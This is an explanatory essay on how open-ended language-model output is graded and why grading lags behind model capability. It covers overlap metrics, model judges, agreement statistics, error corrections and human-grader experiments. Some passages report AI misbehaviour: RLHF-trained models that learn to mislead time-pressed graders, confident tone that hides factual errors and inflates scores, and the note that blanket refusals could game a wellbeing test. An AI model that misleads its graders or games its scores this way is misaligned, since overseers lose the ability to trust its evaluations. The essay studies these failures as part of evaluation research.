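# Why open-ended output from language models is getting harder to evaluate, and how little is invested in evaluating it

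## What open-ended output is and what it takes to score it

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from very large amounts of text how to respond to text from a user. ChatGPT and Claude are well-known products that run on such models. Evaluating a model means giving it tasks and scoring its responses. Developers use the scores to tell whether a new version is better than the last one, customers use them to choose a product, and governments draw on them when writing rules for AI.

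Some tasks are easy to score. A multiple-choice question has one right letter, so a short script can check the model's choice against the answer key. A function can be written in many ways, but every correct version gives the same results when it runs. In *How to Evaluate AI that's Smarter than Us*, the engineer Chip Huyen uses the example of a function that finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers. If it returns anything other than 5 for 15 and 20, it is wrong. Programmers used such checks, called unit tests, long before AI wrote any code.

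Output is open-ended when many different answers are acceptable and no complete list of them exists. Examples include a summary of a medical trial and advice about quitting a job. Neither has an answer key or any code that can be run to check it, and two good summaries of the same trial may not have a single sentence in common.

Whether output is open-ended depends more on the task than on the subject. An examiner can test mathematics with multiple-choice questions or by asking for full written solutions. Code that passes all its tests can still be too tangled to maintain. *Evaluate AI Systems*, the fourth chapter of Huyen's *AI Engineering* (O'Reilly), offers no exact measure of readability, only subjective grading.

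### Comparing words with a reference answer

When a task has no answer key, the older method is to write one good answer, called the reference, and have a program measure how much the model's output overlaps with it. BLEU, a 2002 measure for machine translation, calculates the share of the output's words and short phrases that also occur in the reference, and penalizes outputs that are too short. ROUGE, a 2004 measure for summaries, calculates how much of the reference appears in the output, and common versions combine this with the share of the output that appears in the reference to give one score.

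Suppose the reference is "The new drug did not reduce the risk of stroke." One model writes "The new drug did reduce the risk of stroke," and another writes "Patients taking the medicine had strokes just as often." The simplest combined version of the score is twice the number of words an output shares with the reference, divided by their total length, which is 19 words for either output. The first output reverses the finding but shares nine words with the reference, so it scores 18/19, or 0.95. The second is an accurate paraphrase but shares only "the," so it scores 2/19, or 0.11. *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (2026), a paper on machine-written peer reviews, describes the same flaw, in which a review that uses "inadequate" where the reference uses "insufficient" gets no credit for the word, while one that uses the reference's vocabulary to argue the opposite scores well.

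This happens on real benchmarks too (a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models). *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering* (2021) examined a benchmark in which systems write paragraph-length answers to everyday questions. Repeating the question five times, without answering it, scored 20.0 on a version of ROUGE, higher than two published systems (16.1 and 18.5). Human-written answers scored 21.2 and the paper's own system scored 24.4, but people who compared the two preferred the human answer 68% of the time and the system's 14%.

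Newer measures turn each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and then check how close two embeddings are. This lets them recognize similar meanings expressed in different words. But *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric* (Oliva, Correia and colleagues, 2025) points out that a sentence and its negation can have close embeddings, so these measures might get the stroke example wrong as well.

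Word counting can still work when someone can already supply good answers. *BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested BLEU on about 900 chatbot conversations in which a user had picked the better of two answers. With five reference answers written by other models, BLEU matched the user's choice 74.2% of the time, compared with 65.1% for always choosing the longer answer and about 77% for two models built to predict human preferences. With a single reference from a weak model, BLEU's agreement fell to 60.9%. In a wider sample, BLEU also did poorly on mathematics, where equivalent expressions can look quite different.

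Novikova and colleagues, in a 2017 result cited by Oliva and colleagues, also found that word-overlap measures struggled to separate middling text from good text, though they could spot poor systems. As models improve, more of the comparisons that matter are between middling and good text, where these measures are weakest.

### Ways of assigning a score

A grader is a person, a program or another model that assigns the score. The table shows how the main methods would score a one-paragraph summary of a drug trial.

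| Method | What happens | Applied to the summary |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic test | A program checks the output mechanically | Is it under 150 words, and does it give the number of patients? |
| Reference comparison | A program or a model measures closeness to an answer written beforehand | How much does it share with a doctor's own summary? |
| Human rating | A person scores the output | A doctor reads the trial and the summary and gives 4 out of 5 |
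| Pairwise comparison | The grader says which of two outputs is better and scores neither alone | A doctor reads two summaries and picks one |
| Rubric | The grader works through a written list of criteria, often weighted | Two points for the main result, one for side effects, minus one for each invented figure |
| Model judge | A language model does the grading | A second model reads the trial, the summary and the rubric, and returns a score |

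Evaluators can combine these methods because some determine who grades and others determine what question the grader answers. A person or a model can apply a rubric or make pairwise comparisons.

*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a January 2026 guide from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, compares programs, human experts and models as graders. Programs are fast, cheap and repeatable, but they reject good answers that the test's author did not foresee. Anthropic's model Opus 4.5 once "failed" a flight-booking task because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that got the customer a better result. Developers use expert human judgment as the standard for checking the other graders, but it is slow and expensive. Models can grade free text in bulk, but they have biases and need to be checked against human judgment.

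Scores also depend on what the grader is asked. Picking the better of two answers is often easier than giving either one a mark out of ten, but the winner may still be bad. Ten models make 45 possible pairs and a hundred make 4,950, so ranking systems sample the pairs. Rubrics make the grader's reasons visible. Anthropic describes how Descript, a video-editing company, grades its editing assistant on whether it avoided breaking things, did what the user asked, and did it well. Somebody has to define "well", because a vague rubric produces inconsistent scores.

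### Reliability, validity and agreement by chance

Reliability is how consistently repeated measurements or different graders give the same result. Validity is how well a score measures what it is said to measure. The word-counting program in the stroke example is perfectly reliable, since it returns 0.95 and 0.11 every time, but it has no validity as a measure of accuracy.

A textbook from the Stanford AIMS Lab says of words like "reasoning", whose meaning researchers still dispute: "Without clear construct definitions, validity analysis has no target." (A construct is the quality a test is meant to capture.) Everyday criteria have the same problem. Huyen compares three open-source tools that each score faithfulness, meaning how closely an answer sticks to its source material. One scores it from 1 to 5, another gives 0 or 1, and the third says yes or no, each with different instructions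 to the model judge. A 3 from one tool therefore can't be compared with a "no" from another.

Medical statistics uses the terms "validity" and "reliability" more narrowly. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* defines validity as a grader's agreement with an accepted correct verdict, and reliability as agreement between graders when no such verdict exists. AI researchers call the accepted verdict ground truth. Open-ended output usually lacks one, so many studies can report only agreement between graders, who can agree because they share a mistake.

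Raw agreement also flatters graders, because two people who hand out verdicts at random will sometimes coincide. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose two graders each pass 90% of a model's answers and agree on 85% of them. If they had decided at random at those rates, both would pass an answer 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time and both would fail it 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time. They would therefore agree 82% of the time by chance, so kappa is (0.85 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.17.

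The 85% agreement rate means little if the purpose of grading is to find bad answers, because the two graders rarely fail the same ones. Each grader fails 20 of the 200 answers, but only five answers fail with both. Of the 35 answers that at least one grader failed, the other grader passed 30.

The same 85% agreement can be much further above chance. In a worked example from *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* (Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix, 2025), two obstetricians agree on 17 of 20 fetal heart-rate traces. One calls 30% of the traces abnormal and the other 45%, so they would agree by chance on only 52%, which gives a kappa of 0.69.

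Kappa therefore depends on the mix of cases as well as on the graders, so comparing it across studies is risky. In *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026) describe two examiners who agreed on 53 of 60 dogs' eyes, or 88%. Their kappa was only 0.18 because nearly every eye passed. When the researchers rebalanced the data to make passes and fails about equal, keeping the number of disagreements the same, kappa rose to 0.77. They suggest reporting agreement on passes and fails separately, which gave 94% and 22% for the original data. The same problem can arise when graders score strong AI models, whose answers mostly pass.

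A model's answers also vary from run to run, so a single run can make it look better or worse than it is. Anthropic calculates that a model with a 75% chance of success on each attempt will succeed three times in a row only about 42% of the time.

### When quality depends on who is asking

Even a careful grader sometimes can't judge an answer by reading it, because its quality depends on facts that aren't in the text. In a 2026 call for research on how AI affects users' wellbeing, Anthropic gives the example of someone who asks about losing weight. Advice on balanced diets and workout routines is reasonable for most people, but the same advice could harm a person with a history of disordered eating. A user in distress may also reveal the danger only late in a long conversation, so grading one reply at a time would miss it.

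Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, the guidance that accompanies the call, asks for conversations with several turns and for clinicians to help design the test and settle borderline cases. It also asks researchers to count needless refusals as failures, because otherwise a model could score perfectly by refusing to discuss food at all.

*Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) tried to measure how knowing about the user changes safety ratings of a model's advice. The researchers collected health and money advice from three leading models of 2025. A model judge rated the advice's safety from 1 to 7, once with no information about the user and once with a detailed profile. With the profile, the rating dropped from 5 ("safe") to 3 ("somewhat unsafe") for highly vulnerable users, and stayed level or rose a little for users with few vulnerabilities.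 Letting the imagined users mention up to five facts about themselves in the question did not fully close the gap. The researchers had not checked their judge against human experts, so the direction of the effect is more believable than its size.

Expert ratings of real model answers support the same conclusion. In *Food Noise & False Safety*, Pucci, Hemendinger and colleagues (2026) wrote thousands of requests about food, some neutral and some with warning signs, such as "I have anorexia. Can I eat butter?" A single eating-disorder clinician, who is also a co-author, rated 268 of the answers. The clinician judged unsafe up to about 30% of the answers to neutral requests and 68.2% of the answers to requests with warning signs. The three models were small ones from 2024, so these percentages are weak evidence about today's best systems.

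For advice like this, the correct score depends on both the answer and the person receiving it. Kempermann and colleagues prepared nine user profiles for each topic, so a single answer could need nine scores. Research reports have a milder version of the problem. Anthropic notes that a market overview, a background check before an acquisition and a scientific review each call for a different standard of "comprehensive", and experts may disagree about whether a given report meets it.

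### Why evaluation might be getting harder

Huyen's *AI Engineering* (2025) gives several reasons to expect evaluation to fall behind. They come from a practitioner's experience and are best read as claims to test.

One reason Huyen gives is that better models need more expert graders. Most people can spot a mistake in a first grader's sum, but very few can spot one in doctoral-level mathematics. Fluent output is also harder to check. A gibberish book summary is obviously bad, but checking a coherent one may require reading the book. Huyen also notes that as models finish whole tasks by themselves, graders may be able to check the result and ignore the steps, just as it is easier to see who won a chess game than to judge one move. This helps only when the result can be checked, and Huyen's next reason is that open-ended tasks, such as writing an essay, lack a ground truth to check against.

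*Notes on 'AI Engineering' (Chip Huyen) chapter 3* (2025), a reader's summary of the chapter, adds that many models are black boxes, which means that evaluators can only send inputs and read outputs. It is unclear how much this hinders evaluation, since a grader can mark a model's essay without seeing inside the model. The limit matters more for explaining a failure or checking whether the model was trained on the test questions.

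Benchmarks can also become saturated, which means the best models score so high that the benchmark no longer separates them. GLUE, a language-understanding benchmark from 2018, needed a harder successor after about a year. In April 2025, *Toward Generalizable Evaluation in the LLM Era*, by Cao, Hong and colleagues, called FrontierMath the most difficult mathematics dataset, with leading models scoring around 3%. By September 2026 models had reached 94%, according to Benjamin Todd's October 2026 review of AI forecasts, "AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it".

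Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) found in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* that 29 of 60 benchmarks were saturated. They divide the gap between the best and fifth-best model by the statistical error expected in that gap to get R, then compute an index, exp(−R²), which approaches 1 as the leaders become indistinguishable. To stop huge benchmarks from dominating, they use the square root of the number of questions. If a benchmark has 10,000 questions and the two models score 92% and 90%, they calculate the error as if there were only 100 questions. The expected error is then about 4 points, R is about 0.5 and the index is 0.78, above their cutoff of 0.7. With all 10,000 questions counted, the error shrinks to 0.4 points and the same gap looks decisive. When they tried the full count on their data, the ranking of benchmarks hardly changed but only 18% stayed in the same category, so the ranking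 depends much less on how questions are counted than the figure of 29 does.

Open-ended benchmarks in that study were no more resistant to saturation than closed-ended ones, so replacing multiple choice with essays does not by itself keep a benchmark useful for longer. Benchmarks with larger test sets were more resistant, and those with expert-curated questions seemed to be too, though the evidence was less certain. Saturation can also be good news if the test was valid and the models have really mastered the task.

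Open-ended output is also harder to evaluate because general-purpose models have no fixed scope. A translation system had one job, so a test could cover most of it, but every request to a chatbot can be a new task. Cao and colleagues describe a growing mismatch between what models can do and what any finite test set covers.

Huyen's last reason is that much less money and effort goes into evaluating models than into making them more capable. Even if spending on evaluation is rising fast, it could still be falling further behind spending on capabilities.

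## Theory: why imperfect grading matters more as models improve

Part of Huyen's case follows from simple algebra. Suppose every output is either good or bad, and a grader passes or fails it. Let s be the share of good outputs that the grader passes, and f the share of bad outputs that it passes. A perfect grader has s = 1 and f = 0. If p is the model's true success rate, the share of its outputs that pass is

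q = sp + f(1 − p)

The first term is the good outputs that pass, and the second is the bad outputs that pass. Collecting the terms in p gives q = f + (s − f)p, so every point of real improvement adds only s − f points to the score.

With a grader that has s = 0.9 and f = 0.2, a model that succeeds 60% of the time scores 62%, and one that succeeds 70% of the time scores 69%. The ten-point gap shrinks to seven, but the better model still comes first. This ranking always holds if s is greater than f and both are the same for every model.

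Graders may make more mistakes on some models' answers than on others'. A third model could have a true success rate of 65% but give more persuasive bad answers, so that the grader passes 40% of them. It would score 0.9 × 0.65 + 0.4 × 0.35 = 72.5% and overtake the model that succeeds 70% of the time. Any pass rate above 30% on its bad answers would have been enough. A longer test wouldn't fix this, because the third model would still score about 72.5% on a million questions.

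### The same grader on a better model

Now take a slightly better grader, with s = 0.95 and f = 0.2, and give it 2,000 outputs from each of two models.

| True success rate | Bad outputs the grader fails | Good outputs the grader fails | Share of "fail" verdicts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 800 of 1,000 | 50 of 1,000 | 94% |
| 95% | 80 of 100 | 95 of 1,900 | 46% |

The grader is the same in both rows, but the stronger model produces so few bad outputs that the good ones the grader wrongly fails outnumber them. A developer who reads the failed outputs to find out what to fix will spend more than half of that time on good ones.

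This grader also caps the score at 95%, which is what a flawless model gets. A model that succeeds 99% of the time gets 94.25%, and one that succeeds 95% of the time gets 91.25%. Cutting the failure rate from 5% to 1% is a large improvement for users, but it raises the score by only three points.

Progress also changes which of the grader's mistakes matter most. The formula weights f by 1 − p and s by p. As models improve, persuasive bad answers therefore distort the average score less, and good answers that the grader wrongly fails distort it more. Suppose one model succeeds 95% of the time and another 97%, but the better one finds more unusual solutions, so the grader passes only 92% of its good outputs instead of 95%. The better model then scores 89.8% and the worse one 91.3%. The flight-booking grader made this kind of mistake when it failed Opus 4.5 for finding a loophole.

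All of this holds s and f fixed, but in practice they may change. f rises if better models make subtler mistakes and falls if graders improve. Only experiments on people and on model judges can show which effect is larger.

A model judge can reverse the ranking of the models it grades. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove this for yes/no questions that a judge grades against its own answers. Suppose the judge gets 80 of 100 questions right. Models A and B also get those 80 right, and of the other 20, A gets 5 right and B gets 15. Because each question has only two possible answers, a model that is wrong on the same question as the judge must have given the same answer. So A matches the judge on 80 + 15 = 95 questions and B on 80 + 5 = 85, which ranks A first, although A's true score is 85 and B's is 95.

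Real models rarely nest so neatly. Dorner and colleagues marked ten leading models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, using Llama 3 70B's answers as the key. Llama 3 70B gets 79% of the questions right. The resulting ranking was badly scrambled but not reversed.

A judge that agrees closely with experts can still rank models wrongly. If it agrees with the ground truth on a share r of a model's outputs, that model's score can be off by 1 − r in either direction, so only a gap larger than 2(1 − r) between two models guarantees their ranking. Model judges reached about 85% agreement with experts on MT-Bench, a chatbot benchmark, which puts that threshold at 30 points. A two-point gap, typical of leading models, would need 99% agreement on every model compared. These are worst cases, and a judge whose errors fall evenly on all models would do much better.

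### How many questions a comparison needs

Even with a perfect grader, a score depends partly on luck, because a test contains only some of the questions it might have contained. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) applies standard statistics by treating the questions as a random draw from a much larger pool. The standard error is the typical distance between the measured score and the score on the whole pool. For pass-or-fail questions it is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the fraction passed and n is the number of questions. A model that passes 80 of 100 has a standard error of 4 points. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side, so it runs from about 72% to 88%. Halving the width of that interval takes four times as many questions.

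To compare two models on the same questions, an evaluator needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.842)² × V / d²

Here d is the gap the evaluator hopes to detect, and V is how much the difference between the two models' scores varies from question to question. The 1.96 keeps false alarms to 5%, and the 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of that size. In Miller's example, detecting a three-point gap with V = 1/9 takes 969 questions, but this leaves out random variation in the models' answers. If each model gives a single pass-or-fail answer to each question, Miller's figures for that variation raise V to 4/9 and the requirement to about 3,900 questions.

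The questions also have to be independent. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, so a model that misreads one passage may get several questions wrong. When Miller allowed for this in results from Anthropic's models, the standard error tripled. Similarly, if an essay is graded on 20 criteria that tend to pass or fail together, the 20 marks provide little more information than one.

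These numbers rise as models improve. Suppose a developer tests the old and new versions of a model on separate random questions, with perfect grading and the same statistical error rates as above. Showing that failures have fallen from 10% to 5% takes about 430 questions per version, while showing a fall from 2% to 1% takes about 2,300. An imperfect grader increases the number further. Distinguishing a model that gets 90% of questions right from one that gets 93% right takes about 1,350 questions per model with perfect grading, and about 3,100 with the grader from the table.

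More data reduces only the random part of the error. In one experiment in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026), a biased judge was allowed 120 pairwise comparisons to find the best items. Choosing the comparisons more cleverly raised the share of the true top items it found from 0.50 to 0.51. Correcting the bias alone raised it to 0.61, and doing both raised it to 0.82.

### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

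Anyone who knows s and f can run the first formula backwards:

p = (q − f) / (s − f)

With s = 0.9 and f = 0.2, a score of 69% becomes 0.49/0.7 = 70%, the true rate. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, which also miss some cases and raise false alarms. To use it on a model judge, evaluators have experts label a sample of outputs, then estimate s and f by counting how often the judge passes the good ones and the bad ones.

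*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) studies when this correction goes wrong. One danger is that dividing by s − f magnifies errors when s − f is small. If a judge passes 60% of good answers and 50% of bad ones, s − f is 0.1, so a one-point error in the raw score becomes a ten-point error in the corrected score.

The correction can also mislead when evaluators save money on labels by measuring s and f once and reusing them for every model, because this assumes that the judge treats all models alike. The persuasive model's 72.5% becomes (0.725 − 0.2)/0.7 = 75%, when the truth is 65%. This makes the comparison worse, since the persuasive model's false lead over the better model grows from 3.5 points to 5.

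Fiedler found a real case among the biology questions of MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. By the answer key, Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, scored 4.8 points higher than Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B. The raw verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting those verdicts with shared error rates put it 33 points behind, with a confidence interval that excluded the true difference. The judge's s − f was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, so its verdicts on Gemma were barely better than guesses. A second judge had the same problem.

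A correction that used separate expert labels for each model ranked the models in the right order, but it tripled the gap to about 15 points. On mathematics questions, where the two models were nearly tied and the judges were more accurate, the separate correction worked well, but the shared correction still showed one model clearly ahead.

### How much expert labor a judge can save

The safer method that Fiedler tested is a version of prediction-powered inference. The judge grades a very large number of a model's outputs, and experts grade a small random sample of them. Evaluators measure the average difference between the judge's and the experts' grades on that sample, then subtract it from the judge's overall score. They don't have to assume that the judge treats models alike, but they need new expert labels for every new model.

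Dorner and colleagues asked how many expert labels a judge can save in this way. They proved that when the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, no correction method can save more than half of them, however many outputs the judge grades.

The proof assumes that verdicts are pass or fail, that the experts' sample is random, that the method doesn't model which questions are difficult, and that its estimates must be right on average. "No more accurate" means that the judge agrees with the experts at least 50% of the time, but at a rate no higher than the model's success rate. This comparison makes most sense when grading a task is about as hard as doing it.

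Experts have to measure the judge's mistakes, which are at least as common as the failures they want to count. Suppose a model fails 5% of the time and the judge is wrong 5% of the time. Estimating either rate takes about the same number of expert labels, so correcting for the judge's errors saves no labels compared with having the experts count the failures directly. The best weighted mix of the two approaches saves some labels, but never more than half.

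In general, the factor is at most 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. For the grader in the table, with s = 0.95 and f = 0.2, the factor is about 2.4 on the model that succeeds half the time and 1.5 on the model that succeeds 95% of the time. With a large number of judge verdicts, an evaluation that would otherwise need 1,000 expert labels needs about 425 for the weaker model and about 665 for the stronger one.

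Dorner and colleagues also computed the largest possible savings factor on MMLU and MT-Bench with the best judges of 2024. With pass-or-fail verdicts, the factor stayed below two, often well below, except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. When the judge could express its uncertainty as a probability, the factor rose, slightly exceeding two for a model five points less accurate than the judge but staying below two for models near the judge's level. The result also applies to human graders. If crowdworkers are less accurate than the model they grade, there is a limit to how many expert labels their work can save.

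### Judges with partly known error rates

The factor-of-two limit applies to methods that are right on average, so a method that accepts a small bias can avoid it. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) does this by estimating the model's failure rate and the judge's error rates together, while requiring the error rates to stay within plausible bounds.

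Their formulas show how much it helps to know the judge's error rates. Suppose evaluators of the 95% model have 1,000 expert labels and 100,000 verdicts from the judge in the table. If they have to estimate the judge's error rates from the expert labels, adding the verdicts makes each label as useful as about 1.5 labels without them. If they already know the error rates exactly, each label is as useful as about 34.

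Nobody has exact error rates for a new model, so Shen and colleagues compute the bounds from the expert labels they already have. On tests with toxic comments and unsafe chatbot answers, their method cut the average squared error by up to about 9% compared with the usual corrections. Letting the error rates vary with the judge's confidence raised the reduction to about 30%, mostly when expert labels were scarce. Both reductions are useful but much smaller than 34-fold.

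Wrong bounds also bias the estimate, and collecting more data reduces only the random error. The estimate is especially sensitive to s for strong models. If evaluators believe s is 0.95 when it is 0.93, the backwards formula gives a failure rate of 7.5% for a model that fails 5% of the time.

Sometimes the evaluator needs only a yes or no, such as whether a model's failure rate is below a safety limit. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives a test that limits the chance of certifying an unsafe model even when the judge is imperfect. Suppose the limit is 25%, the evaluator accepts a 5% chance of wrongly certifying a model, and experts have labeled 100 outputs. With those labels alone, a standard test certifies a model only if its measured failure rate is below about 18%. Adding 10,000 verdicts from the judge in the table raises that threshold to only about 19%, because the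 100 labels are also the only evidence about the judge. If the evaluator knew the judge's error rates exactly, the threshold would be about 24%. If the judge is poor enough, the evaluator does better to use the expert labels alone.

### When checking is easier than producing

The strongest objection to this pessimism is that checking an answer often takes far less skill than finding it. For example, finding the two prime factors of a very long number is hard, but a computer can multiply them back together instantly. Dorner and colleagues extend their theorem to cover such cases. If a judge makes a tenth as many mistakes as the model, each expert label can be as useful as up to 20 without the judge.

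In mathematics, for example, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on November 20, 2026. The hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, had been open since 1859. Alpöge, a mathematician, found the proof with Claude, and it runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language for formal proofs. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) explains that a formal proof goes down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic, usually with a computer checking every step. No person could read 17 million lines with that care, but volunteers certified the proof in about a day.

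In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the communities behind Lean and its shared mathematics library, Mathlib, describe how they checked the proof. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors, and two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proved was the one in Mathlib. Several separately written programs then checked the logic. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein reports another check, which covered all 175,187 files and found that the main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms.

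In the first formula, such a checker has an f very close to zero, and f is the same for every author, however persuasively they write. Lean's users had to work for this reliability, though. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a spike in bugs found that year with the help of AI models, both in Lean's kernel, the small program that makes the final check of every proof, and in other checkers. Developers responded by writing additional independent checkers, including some with proofs of their own correctness.

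Even a perfect checker confirms only the statement it is given. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) warns readers to test AI-written Lean code before trusting it. One reason, given in a passage of the post quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), is that about 38 of the 290 results with code have code that does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed that the code covered the main theorem, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" could easily have assumed that it did.

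### What an essay lacks, and what splitting it up can do

Everyone agreed on what a proof of the Riemann hypothesis had to show before anyone could produce one. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) published a formal statement of the hypothesis in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* sixteen months before the proof appeared, but nobody has a comparable statement of what makes a market overview good.

A proof contains everything needed to check it, but a research report makes claims about the world, so the grader has to look things up in sources that may be wrong or conflict. The report's conclusion also often depends on how much weight each piece of evidence deserves, which no rule of logic can settle.

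Computers confirmed within a day that the Riemann proof is correct, but explaining it to mathematicians is open-ended work. Rubinstein's guide, written with three AI systems, had reached 265 pages by November 22 and still relied on 13 statements it did not prove. Lean can't check whether the guide is clear or picks out the right ideas.

Evaluators can grade open-ended work more like a proof by splitting it into parts that are easier to check. The survey *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) covers graders that base their verdict on explicit checks instead of reading the output once and giving a score. For a research report, such a grader might list the factual claims and look up each one.

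Suppose a report makes 50 factual claims, and a checker passes 98% of true claims and 10% of false ones. If the checker's mistakes are independent, a report with no errors has only a 36% chance of passing without a flag, so the checker is a poor test of whole reports. But it raises only one false alarm per report on average and catches 90% of false claims, so an expert can review one or two flagged claims instead of all 50.

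The saving depends on the checker's errors being independent of the author's. If the two are similar models that learned the same false fact, the checker may pass exactly the claims that most need an expert. Adding another model to judge the checker may not help. *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira, 2026) lists shared biases and cost among the unsolved problems of that approach.

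Splitting also misses what the author left out. A summary of a drug trial can make 50 true claims and omit that the drug damaged some patients' livers. A rubric can include a line for side effects, as the one in the earlier table does, because everyone knows drugs have them. But for a question nobody has studied, knowing which lines the rubric needs may take as much expertise as writing the answer.

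## Experiments on human graders

Corrections for a model judge's mistakes use human verdicts as ground truth, so if the human graders pass bad answers, the corrected score counts those answers as good. Human graders have their own s and f in the noisy-grader formula, and both depend on who the graders are, how long they have and what they look at.

### Readers who judge by style

Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, tested whether untrained readers could tell machine-written text from human-written text. They recruited 780 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. Each person read five passages of one type (stories, local news articles or recipes) and said whether a person or a machine had written each one. Readers given a mix of human passages and passages from GPT-2, a 2019 model, were right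 57.9% of the time. Those given a mix of human passages and passages from GPT-3, its much larger successor, were right 49.9% of the time, which is no better than guessing. Accuracy fell most on stories, from 62% to 48%.

Readers stayed just as confident when their accuracy fell, choosing "definitely" human or "definitely" machine about half the time with either model. Clark and colleagues sorted 150 of the explanations that readers of GPT-3 passages gave for their choices, and found nearly twice as many remarks about form, such as spelling and tone, as about content. The explanations also contradicted each other, with some readers treating grammar mistakes as a sign of a human writer and others as a sign of a machine.

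Brief training barely helped. Another 1,170 people got written tips, three practice passages with answers, or three pairs of human and machine passages before they started. Only the practice passages had a statistically significant effect, and no training raised accuracy above 55%.

This experiment showed that untrained readers rely on the surface of a text, where GPT-3 made few mistakes. GPT-3's errors were more often in the content, such as false facts, which are easy to miss in a quick reading. The experiment did not measure how well people grade quality, since text can sound human without being good.

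In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) hired crowdworkers to grade news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by models. One group gave each text an overall score from 1 to 5, and a separate group marked which of ten kinds of error, if any, it contained. Hosking and colleagues used both sets of ratings to estimate how much each kind of error lowered the overall score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most, and factual errors lowered it much less.

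In a second experiment, the researchers gave the models hidden instructions to write either assertively or cautiously. They checked a sample of 300 texts themselves to estimate the true number of errors. Crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and more of them in assertive texts. They also thought the cautious texts contained more factual errors than texts written with no instruction about tone, although the researchers had found fewer. The researchers knew what they were testing, so their own labels are only an estimate, but they checked the texts far more carefully than the crowdworkers did.

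In the noisy-grader formula, f is therefore higher for models that sound confident, so a developer can raise a model's score just by changing its tone.

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which graders favored answers that matched their own false beliefs. It also cites evidence that graders agreed only 66% of the time in AlpacaFarm and 63% in MT-Bench, two widely used sets of human preferences. Studies count ties in different ways, so small differences between such figures mean little.

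### Graders working against the clock

Developers often train models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for answers that people are likely to approve of. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how often graders misjudged a model's outputs before and after this training.

In one task, thirty-five people, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes to decide whether a model had correctly answered a question about a long passage. In the other, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run it on their own test cases. The researchers knew the correct verdicts because readers with no time limit had already determined the answers to the questions, and each program had a full set of unit tests.

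For the passage questions, the researchers trained one model on a reward learned from people's verdicts on similar questions. They trained another on a reward learned from votes on Arena, a website where users pick the better of two models' answers.

| Task and source of the reward | Wrong verdicts before training | Wrong verdicts after training |
|---|---|---|
| Passage questions, verdicts on similar questions | 42.9% | 58.5% |
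| Passage questions, crowd votes on Arena | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programs, two simple unit tests | 31.3% | 45.7% |

In one case, the graders were wrong more often than the 50% expected from random guessing. The training had barely changed how often the models were right, so the graders made more mistakes because the outputs had become harder to judge.

The result applies best to rushed graders, since the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), far more than most people can read in three minutes. It does not show whether experts with plenty of time would be misled in the same way. The models were also small, with about 7 billion parameters each.

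### How experts graded professional work in GDPval

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) gave graders both expertise and time. The OpenAI researchers collected 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including law, nursing and real estate. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. Each task has a request, often with reference files, and a deliverable, such as a spreadsheet or a slide deck. A typical task takes an expert about seven hours.

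For 220 of the tasks, the researchers asked other experts in the same occupation to compare the professional's deliverable with those of seven models. The graders read the request and the files, then ranked two or more deliverables without being told who had made them. Each model did each task three times, and three experts graded each attempt. Experts took an average of 109 minutes to grade a task for the first time.

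The comparison was not perfectly blind. The researchers removed model names from the filenames but did not change the writing style, so an expert who knew the models' habits could sometimes guess which model's work they were grading. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and xAI's Grok occasionally called itself Grok.

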